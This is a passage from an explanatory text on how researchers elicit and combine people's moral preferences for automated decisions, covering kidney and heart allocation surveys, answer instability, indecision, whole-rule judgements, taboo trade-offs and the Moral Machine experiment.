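In the kidney survey, participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included this patient. They chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4% of that patient's comparisons. Drinking counted for more than cancer, since a young patient in remission who rarely drank ranked above a young heavy drinker with no other illness.

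Freedman and colleagues gave each patient a score p = exp(U), so that the chance of choosing A over B is p(A) ÷ [p(A) + p(B)]. The top patient scored 1 and the next 0.236, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first. It doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important, because people can agree almost unanimously about a small difference.

They therefore used the scores cautiously. Nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, so the program first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about 61.7% of patients, the same as the standard program. But it matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because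 of their own or their donor's blood type.

Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made very little difference. So the survey only needed to produce the right ranking to break ties, which is much easier than getting the exchange rates right.

A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that such a program will always rank the top patient above the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily. About 9% of people would choose the drinker, according to the fitted scores. A better fit would not settle whether a minority of that size should ever decide the outcome, because that depends on how people's judgements should be combined.

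Freedman and colleagues did not recommend adopting their weights. The participants were online workers who had no expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. But the alternative to a survey is also weak, since existing exchanges often rely on weights that a committee sets in an opaque and ad hoc way.

### Weighted sums and rules of thumb

A weighted sum may predict people's choices well without resembling the way they make them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asked participants how well five strategies described their own kidney decisions: adding up weighted features, following gut feeling, avoiding regret, seeking satisfaction or pride, and applying a series of if-then rules with cut-offs.

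Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built some of these habits into the model. They describe participants who cared only whether a patient had any dependants, however many, and others who used *tallying*, which counts the attributes that favour each patient and ignores by how much. In their model a person first edits each attribute, perhaps by applying a cut-off or giving less weight to each additional year, and then combines the results:

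U = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve learned from the answers, instead of the straight line in the linear model. One attribute can also change the curve for another.

They tested the model on earlier kidney surveys, fitting it to 70% of each person's answers and predicting the other 30%. They also tested it on simulated people programmed to use rules of thumb.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated people |
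|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Edited attributes | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the added realism raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Cousins and colleagues argue that its main benefit is that people can understand and check the model. For one participant, P4, the learned curves suggested that extra years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependants, and that the first dependant counted for much more than the second. The linear model missed both patterns, yet it predicted 76% of P4's choices, compared with 78% for the model with curves, a difference well within the margin of error.

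If the curves are right, there is no single number of years that P4 would trade for a dependant. The problem is even clearer for a respondent who always chooses the patient with more dependants and considers years of life only to break a tie. If no question in the survey involves a difference of more than ten years, a weighted sum in which a dependant counts for eleven years will predict every answer she gives. It will make the wrong prediction when a real patient has one fewer dependant than another but stands to gain fifteen more years. Holding back some of her answers as a test wouldn't expose the error, because those questions cover the same range.

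### Choosing the next question

The invented driver's choices on the road put her V between 379,000 and 909,000 hours. A question with its break-even point at 644,000 would rule out half of that range, whichever way she answered. Ten questions that each halved the remaining range would leave it about 500 hours wide. *Adaptive questioning*, also called active learning, does something similar with many weights at once. The program keeps track of the weights that fit the answers so far and picks the question that should narrow them most.

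But if her V is 640,000 and she makes a mistake on the first question, every later question will fall in the wrong half of the range. Practical methods therefore allow for some error in the answers.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested adaptive questions on 193 people. The questions compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, described by results such as life-years saved and survival in each age group. Each participant answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, and half the participants started with each kind. The program used each set of answers to recommend one of 25 policies, and the participant then chose between the two recommendations without knowing which was which. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on their adaptive answers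 and 61 chose the one based on their random answers.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) urge caution about active learning in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. Two adaptive methods did better than random questions when each person had steady weights, and the better one kept its advantage when people made mistakes on close calls. But the advantage almost vanished when the weights varied from one question to the next, and it was small or absent for people who used if-then rules. With ten attributes, the adaptive methods could do worse than random questions if a person changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions.

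Real people presumably have some of these habits, and adaptive questions still helped Johnston's participants. The two results are compatible if the habits are usually mild, or if ten questions are too few for them to matter much. But a program that assumes a weighted sum picks the questions that best estimate the weights, and these may be poor questions for discovering that the person doesn't use a weighted sum at all. It therefore seems wise to keep some random questions for testing.

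Other methods can also reduce the number of questions each person has to answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, found in simulations that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used other respondents' answers to help estimate each person's weights. They assumed that these weights vary around a group average, inferred them from eight answers per person about self-driving-car dilemmas on the Moral Machine website, and predicted five more. The predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128. The drawback is that the model's estimates for someone with unusual values are skewed towards the majority until that person has answered enough questions.

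### Comparing patients or comparing outcomes

Freedman's participants chose between patients, while Johnston's chose between the results of whole policies. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that the second approach is better because choices between patients don't separate people's goals from their beliefs about how to achieve them. Someone who gives a heart to the sickest patient may care about urgency for its own sake, or may believe that helping the sickest saves the most lives. If that belief is false, a program that learns from the choice will copy the mistake.

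The scoring system that the United States recently adopted for donor lungs relied on asking participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more if everything else were equal. A sensible answer depends on knowing how blood type affects a patient's chance of finding a donor, and few people know this. Questions about outcomes instead include the consequences, as the taxi question included the number of deaths.

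Totals can also hide the fact that a policy saves many life-years by passing over patients for reasons the respondent would find unacceptable. And people can imagine two patients more easily than two sets of national statistics.

### Forty questions about hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues described each heart-transplant policy by six results: the life-years gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the distance hearts travel, and the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups (patients from economically distressed communities and patients who are biologically hard to match).

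In one sample question, option B gained 2,447 more life-years per year than option A and had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but it had 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The program chose the questions adaptively. It needed about 40 per person, with a range from 17 to 74. Twenty-six people finished, and another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average.

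Each person who finished then answered ten random questions as a test. The weights learned for each person predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those the person had called too close. Accuracy rose to 91.2% under a more lenient rule, which also counted an answer as correct if the model favoured the other option by no more than 0.1.

Thirteen of the participants had explained some of their choices in writing. On their 130 answers, the linear model was right 82.3% of the time and the best attempt by a language model that read the explanations was right 79.2% of the time, a difference of four answers. Two of the three language models were small (GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with seven billion parameters), so a stronger model might well do better.

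The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights. Each weight applies to a measure's whole range, which was 5 to 22 years for life-years gained per heart and 50 to 100% for survival on the waiting list. The weights for these two were 0.37 and 0.28, so

one year per heart = 0.37 ÷ 17 = 0.0218

one percentage point of survival = 0.28 ÷ 50 = 0.0056

A percentage point of survival on the waiting list is therefore worth about 0.26 years of life gained per transplanted heart. The survey's figures imply about 3,500 hearts a year and 50 deaths per percentage point, so preventing one death on the waiting list counts the same as gaining about 18 years of life through transplants. Individuals' weights on survival varied widely, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

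A neural network then learned an allocation policy from records for January to March 2019. It was trained to imitate the choices that would have maximised average utility if every future donor and patient had been known. The researchers compared it with the current US policy in a simulation of April to December 2019. The US policy ranks patients in tiers by urgency, blood type and distance. They also tested a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years.

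| | Weight | Current policy | Greedy rule | Learned policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
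| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best utility | | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The learned policy reached 95% of the highest utility possible for an allocator that knows the future, and the current policy reached 66%.

The utility is an average over 26 people recruited through academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the result as aligned with human values, but there is no reason to think this group represents patients, donors' families or the public. Nearly half of the people who started are not included, and they may have had different priorities or found the questions harder.

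The percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If the utility counted life-years from 0 instead of from 5, every exchange rate would stay the same, but the current policy would score 73% and the learned policy 96%. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight each alternative closes. The learned policy closes about 84% of that gap, and the greedy rule, which needs no survey, closes about 77%.

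About nine tenths of the learned policy's gain over the current one comes from life-years, which are predicted by a statistical model. The learned policy chooses patients partly by predicted life-years, and the simulation also scores it on predicted life-years, so prediction errors would tend to make its gain look larger than it is.

The comparison is little help in judging whether 18 years per death is the right rate. The learned policy does better than the current one on every measure except distance, so almost any set of weights would rank it higher, including six equal ones. The survey matters more for the choice between the learned policy and the greedy rule, because the learned policy helps patients from distressed communities and hard-to-match patients but yields slightly fewer life-years.

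### Letting people correct the weights

Anyone can read weights like these, but respondents rarely get the chance to object to them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) gave respondents that chance in *From Weights to Words*, using everyday moral dilemmas written in ordinary prose, with no table of attributes. A language model can turn each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, but twenty choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could read that many weights anyway.

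The researchers therefore had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The program located each dimension within the 4,096 numbers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with only ten weights.

In the experiment, 450 people each made twenty choices about which action was "more ethical or understandable". One group only chose. The other two groups also saw, after each choice, three statements of what the model would infer from it. People in one of these groups could affirm or remove each statement, and people in the other could move it along a five-level scale. For example, if someone decides not to tell an employer about a colleague's illness, the model might infer that she values privacy. If she was really trying to protect the colleague's job, she can reject that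 inference.

The program then looked for the weights w that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − c|²

where c holds the weights implied by the person's corrections. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence, and a larger λ keeps all the weights small.

Among people who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted unseen choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random ones. Corrections added a further 4.5 points when people could affirm or remove statements, and 2.3 points when they used the five-level scale. Corrections helped most early on, when there were too few choices to determine most of the weights. People could correct only the ten dimensions they were given, so someone whose real reason was missing could reject a wrong inference but couldn't supply the right one. The dimensions also came from a language model, which may have biases of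 its own.

Participants in both correction groups also preferred the summary of their values that took their corrections into account, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When Wojtowicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 449 people choosing films, affirming or removing statements did not improve the predictions, yet people preferred the corrected summaries by a wider margin than in the experiment on moral dilemmas. Some of them may have been describing the tastes they would like to have.

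## When answers change, conflict or depend on the whole rule

Surveys like these usually question each person only once, and the fitted weights represent that person from then on. This works only if she would answer the same way next week, has an answer to every question, can judge one case without knowing how the machine will treat the others, and is willing to weigh the goods against each other.

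### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, each session had 60 questions, and the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half the questions.

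On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. This is less steady than it sounds, because even someone who answered at random would score at least 50%. A person who makes her usual choice 86% of the time will contradict herself about 24% of the time when she answers the same question twice. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

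Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. People had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, for example, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). They wavered most when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

The formula for pairwise comparisons already allows for changed answers. If patient A's utility is 1.8 higher than patient B's, it predicts that the person will choose A 86% of the time, so a person with fixed weights can still change their answer on a close call. As with the driver's 100 trips, this kind of random variation doesn't change the exchange rates. But if the weights themselves drift, no single exchange rate describes the person.

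To look for drift, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because sixty answers are too few for a precise model. Even simulated people who followed one rule perfectly produced models that agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The models used to compare different people contained less of this error because they drew on all of each person's sessions.

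Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

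They then split the participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted weights. There were 147 people in the steadier half on both and 153 in the less steady half on both. A neural network trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the less steady group. Noise alone would produce some of this gap. But in the less steady group, errors also became more common as more questions came between training and test, at least for models trained on three of the four sessions examined. Constant noise would not produce that pattern. Either these people's weights changed, or they answered more carelessly as the study went on.

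### Mistakes and second thoughts

Participants whose answers and weights were both steady came to rely on fewer attributes over time. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and the choices look the same under both. People may have got tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case a machine should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making many choices, in which case the later answers are better to learn from.

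Interviews can help distinguish a considered revision from a slip. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of the 20 people interviewed changed an opinion while explaining their reasons, which looks more like a revision. If the question comes up again, a slip should usually disappear, whereas a revision should last, and the person should be able to say what changed her mind. An investigator could also show her both answers and ask which one she stands by. People can invent reasons for a careless choice, but asking them is still better than guessing from the choices alone.

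Keswani and colleagues describe one technical remedy that gives recent choices more weight and another that is designed to withstand noisy answers. The first would treat growing fatigue as a change of values, and the second might treat a real change of mind as noise.

Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey is enough when the answers are clear or 80 to 90% stability is acceptable, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. However, repeating questions takes more survey time, and the close calls that are most useful for estimating the weights are also the ones on which people change their answers most. Adaptive questioning seeks out these close calls, so it probably needs repetition more than a random survey does.

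### People who would rather toss a coin

Some people waver because they have no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient. The other, of 62, could also choose to "flip a coin". The table shows the number of votes for the more popular patient in each pair and for the less popular one.

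| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin | Popular patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin votes ignored | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin votes split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | – | 77% |

The figures suggest that people who would have chosen the coin lean towards the more popular patient when forced to pick, about 71% of the time, but less strongly than everyone else. Neither splitting the coin votes equally nor ignoring them reproduces the result when people had to pick a patient. An equal split should reproduce it if people tossed a coin only when they considered the patients equal.

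The choice of method also affects the fitted weights. The average utility gap between the two patients, calculated with the comparison formula, is 1.6 from the forced answers, 2.1 if the investigator ignores the coin votes and 1.2 if she splits them.

Forced answers can also make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. Forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they were allowed to toss a coin instead, most preferred to do that. A machine that learned only from the forced answers would always turn down the second patient because of one extra drink a week.

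In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. They fitted each model to half of a person's 40 answers and tested it on the other half. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best described by a model in which people toss it when the patients are nearly equal, and 22 by one in which they toss it when both patients seem highly deserving. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people hesitate, did best for 30. So a coin vote has no single meaning, but the preferences about age, drinking and dependants were similar whichever explanation the researchers assumed.

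### Several priorities in one person

Six of the 20 people in the kidney interviews expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements. Flanigan and Si reread the transcripts using a looser standard, which included hedging and going back and forth, and found signs of indecision in 18. One person, who had to choose between ten more years for a patient with one dependant and twenty more for a patient with none, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

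Flanigan and Si's model gives a person several priorities, which may favour different options. A weighted sum subtracts the case for B from the case for A and keeps only the difference. Their model keeps both totals:

s₊ = weighted evidence for A

s₋ = weighted evidence for B

The person is indifferent if s₊ + s₋ is below some minimum, because nothing she cares about is at stake. She is conflicted if there is enough evidence but it is too evenly balanced, which means that

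|s₊ − s₋| < τ × (s₊ + s₋)

where τ measures how lopsided the evidence has to be before she can decide. Their examples involve a runaway trolley. The numbers here are invented, with τ and the minimum both set at 0.25.

| The trolley will hit one of | s₊ | s₋ | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Indifferent |
| Her mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflicted |

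A weighted sum treats these two choices as equally close, but the model doesn't. That seems right, because she could readily accept a coin toss in the first case.

An answer of "I can't decide" is also informative. The driver's V lay between 379,000 and 909,000 hours, and her forced answer at 644,000 halved that range to 265,000. Suppose instead that she could decline to answer, and did so only when her V was within 10% of the break-even point. If she declined, V would be between about 580,000 and 708,000, a range of only 129,000 hours. If she answered, V would be outside that band, on the side her answer indicated, leaving a range of about 201,000 hours, so either response would narrow the range more than a forced answer.

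Flanigan and Si tested this on simulated people with five priorities. In one setting, a program that used the undecided answers brought the combined error in the five weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When the simulated people were forced to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the program correctly modelled how they resolved their indecision. Throwing away the undecided answers left the largest error, 0.34. Recording whether a person was indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference, so one "can't decide" button may be enough.

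They also simulated people who, when forced to choose, broke deadlocks in favour of the candidate more like themselves. The learned rule lost only 2.6% of the utility at stake on a typical decision but 39% in the worst case, so average accuracy can hide the harm done by forcing answers.

These results assume that people report indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might report it too often to avoid the effort of deciding. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people choose the coin flip to avoid responsibility, while others may consider it the fair way to decide. The kidney must still go to someone, and only the second motive is a good argument for choosing that person by lottery.

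### Judgements about the whole rule

Suppose a city can slow its driverless taxis in only one of two districts, North or South, during each rush hour, because slowing them in both would leave too few cars free. Slower taxis prevent the same number of injuries in either district at either time. Here are two possible rules:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | North | North |
| Rule 2 | North | South |

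Both rules give the same answer to the question "Which district should have slower taxis in the morning?" But Rule 1 never protects South, and Rule 2 treats the districts equally.

A resident who wants equal protection should answer the morning question with North if South gets the evening, and with South if North does. She isn't told which side gets the evening, so her concern for equality gives her no reason to choose either. Her answers will look just like those of someone who doesn't care about equality. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence balances exactly like this, no number of questions about single cases can reveal how much weight a person gives to such a priority.

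The consequences can be serious. Suppose she gives equality a weight of 0.9 and the safety of her family, who live in North, a weight of 0.1. A rule scores 1 for equality if it protects each district once and 0 otherwise. Its score for family is the share of rush hours in which it protects North. Then

one rush hour each: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

North both times: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

When the questions are asked separately, she can't use equality to choose an answer, so she decides based on her family and answers North each time. A program that takes those answers at face value will recommend protecting North both times, even though she strongly prefers the equal rule.

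A concern for fairness can also mislead the program. A second resident, who has no family in either district, wants each district's share of protection to match its share of people, and 52% of people live in North. He measures unfairness by squaring the gap between the two shares for each district and adding the squares. Protecting each district for one rush hour scores 0.0008, protecting North for both scores 0.46, and protecting South for both scores 0.54. If South has the evening, choosing North for the morning cuts unfairness by 0.54. If North has the evening, choosing South for the morning cuts it by 0.46. If he doesn't know which district has the evening and averages the two cases, he leans slightly towards North. The same happens when he is asked about the evening, so the program again infers that North should have both, although he wants each district to have one.

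Equal treatment also depends on the whole rule. A decision to turn down one patient can't show whether the rule would have turned down an otherwise identical patient of another race.

One remedy is to describe the rest of the rule in the question, for example by saying that South already has slower taxis in the evening. Another is to ask about whole policies, as Johnston and colleagues did with critical-care beds. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how the rule should behave, then using those priorities to interpret their choices, but they have not yet tried this with real people. Their method also wouldn't be enough for the first resident. Her answers to single cases contain no information about how much weight she gives to equality, so the investigator would have to ask her something else.

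### Refusing to trade

Some people object to comparing certain values at all. In experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a child's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose between two sick children instead, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock called the first kind of choice a *taboo trade-off*, because it sets something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. *Robots in the moral loop* similarly notes that people resist making some comparisons of value explicitly.

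In a survey about driving, a respondent who feels this way will choose the option with fewer deaths no matter how many hours the other option offers. She has no indifference point, so the V that a weighted sum assigns her will depend mainly on the most tempting offer in the survey.

People's answers may depend as much on the wording as on the trade itself. Earlier we imagined taxis that save each passenger one minute on ten million trips a year and cause one more death. The same trade can be described as each passenger saving a minute in return for a one in ten million risk of death. Someone might reject the first description as a sale of human life and accept the second without much thought. No single V would then fit her answers, and an investigator would have to show her that the two descriptions are equivalent before asking which answer she stands by.

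A refusal to make trade-offs may also apply only up to a point. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* suggests treating a moral obligation as a threshold. Below the threshold, no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss, but above it trade-offs may be allowed. For example, a taxi company could set a maximum acceptable risk to pedestrians and trade speed against comfort and cost only within that limit. A single weighted sum can't represent this, because its weights are the same on both sides of the threshold.

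The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some goods have no exact exchange rate, even for a person willing to compare them. Suppose someone can't say whether a career in music or in law would be better for her. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter. Often it doesn't, so they can't have been equal. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

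When a respondent can't answer a kidney question, an investigator could try the same test by giving one patient an extra month of life. But if she still couldn't decide, that wouldn't prove Chang right. In Flanigan and Si's model, raising the evidence for A from 0.40 to 0.45 in the trolley example leaves the person conflicted, because the difference of 0.10 is still below the threshold of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, even though the model gives her exact weights. The respondent's indecision could mean that she has an exchange rate and acts on it only when the difference is large, or that no exact rate exists. Either way, it would be more honest to have a machine work with a range of rates than with one number.

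Even firm rules have exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied when people may jump a queue. They analysed the answers of 301 people, who judged cases at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. The researchers suggest, for example, that a deli customer who has dropped a spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, and so can someone who wants a glass of tap water. A customer who wants to buy a fizzy drink can't, even if serving him takes no longer than pouring the water.

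A weighted sum of delay and benefit would not easily separate the water case from the fizzy drink case. Awad and colleagues propose that people normally follow the simple rule but override it when breaking it may lead to a better outcome or when everyone could agree to an exception. To measure whether everyone could agree, they asked participants what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason. This is another judgement about a whole rule, which an investigator would miss by recording only the delay and benefit in each case.

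### Evidence of order

Moral judgements can still be coherent. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if the country bombs no civilians. Bombing saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed, until 4 million civilians are dead and almost all the soldiers are safe. The civilians had opposed the war, and the soldiers were conscripts. Participants judged 21 versions, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian killed.

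Unlike the usual trolley problem, this dilemma allows a compromise, and many people chose one, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues then used the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* to check whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another. Afriat applied this condition to purchases. Here, civilians spared and soldiers saved take the place of goods bought.

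An invented pair of answers shows how someone could fail. In the first war, each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers, as above. In the second, 3 million civilians and 9 million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian killed saves three soldiers. All figures are in millions.

| | Her choice | An option she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| First war | 1 civilian spared, 4.5 soldiers saved | 2.5 civilians spared, 2.25 soldiers saved |
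| Second war | 2.5 civilians spared, 1.5 soldiers saved | 1 civilian spared, 6 soldiers saved |

The option she turned down in the first war is better than the one she chose in the second, since it spares as many civilians and saves more soldiers. Her first answer therefore implies that she ranks "1 and 4.5" above "2.5 and 1.5". By the same reasoning, her second answer implies the opposite ranking. No utility function that counts every life saved as good can produce both answers.

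Guzmán and colleagues report that people's judgements satisfied the axiom. They argue that the mind unconsciously weighs the competing values and picks the option that seems most right. This contradicts psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory that an emotional alarm rules out harming bystanders and can't be weighed against anything else. Greene replied that his theory does allow compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that the theory still can't explain why people's compromises obey the axioms of rational choice.

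The people who compromised provide the most interesting evidence, because someone who spares every civilian in all 21 versions also passes the test but could be following a flat prohibition without weighing anything.

People can be consistent in this way without having fixed weights. Suppose a person always valued one civilian as much as two soldiers. She would kill no civilians when each civilian death saved 1.5 soldiers, and all of them when each saved three. Compromise could be her best option only when each death saved exactly two. People who compromise must therefore have an exchange rate that changes with the number of lives already saved on each side. A survey that offers only two extreme options and fits a weighted sum to the answers can't detect this change.

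The result is also compatible with the kidney studies, in which people changed their answers over days. In Guzmán and colleagues' theory, the mind constructs a ranking of options for the situation at hand and then discards it. A person's answers could therefore be perfectly consistent within each day but follow a different exchange rate on Monday than on Friday.

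## Combining the judgements of many people

A driverless taxi has to follow one rule, even if its passengers, the cyclists it passes and the people who live along the route would each choose a different one. *Aggregation* means combining the judgements of several people into one decision or one set of weights, and the choice of method can change the outcome.

Suppose a city asks three residents how many minutes of delay a taxi should accept to avoid one near miss with a cyclist. They answer 1, 1 and 10, so the median is 1 and the mean is 4. If a side street takes three minutes longer and avoids one near miss, the taxi will take it if it uses the mean but not if it uses the median.

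The median gives the same result as a majority vote on each detour, because two of the three residents would refuse any detour that adds more than a minute per near miss. The mean also reflects how strongly the third resident feels. By their own figures, this detour leaves the two who object worse off by two minutes each and the third better off by seven, a net gain of three. Adding these figures assumes that a minute matters equally to all three. The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the third resident answers 28, the mean rises to 10, the figure she wanted, while the median stays at 1.

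The mean also depends on which way the city asks the question. If it instead asked how many near misses a taxi should have to avoid to justify a minute's delay, the residents would answer 1, 1 and 0.1. The mean of those answers is 0.7, which is equivalent to about 1.4 minutes per near miss instead of 4, while the median is 1 for both questions.

### Forty million decisions

The largest collection of judgements about driving dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and went viral. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups had one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a baby,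 a doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

| Factor | Side that respondents favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Number | More characters over fewer | Strong |
| Age | Young over elderly | Strong |
| Law | People crossing legally over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Moderate |
| Fitness | Fit over less fit | Weak |
| Gender | Women over men | Weak |
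| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | Weak |

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested the six factors that describe the characters (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender), with two dilemmas for each factor, and one was completely random. The program varied the other three factors at random in every dilemma.

Awad and colleagues measured the effect of a factor as the share of cases in which respondents spared one side minus the share in which they spared the other, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The effect of age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two shares add up to 1, and respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect of staying on course was 0.06, a split of about 53% to 47%.

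Only pedestrians can jaywalk, so a simple comparison of pedestrians with passengers would have mixed the effect of a person's position with the effect of breaking the law. Awad and colleagues therefore measured the effect of position only in dilemmas without traffic signals.

The effects also depend on the mix of questions. The main analysis left out a small number of later dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. If such dilemmas had been as common as the others, the researchers would have expected five of the nine effects to halve. The effects are not exchange rates either. Both groups in an age dilemma are the same size, so the answer can't show how many elderly people a respondent would sacrifice for one child. Only the random dilemma could make respondents choose between saving younger people and saving more people.

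Nearly half a million visitors also gave details such as their age, income and politics. None of these characteristics reversed any preference. Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

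The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. They suggest that the sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. But many of the people a car might hit would never visit such a website. A worldwide average also weights each country by its number of respondents, which ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the best-represented country would count more than 4,000 times as much as the least.

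### From answers to an automatic voter

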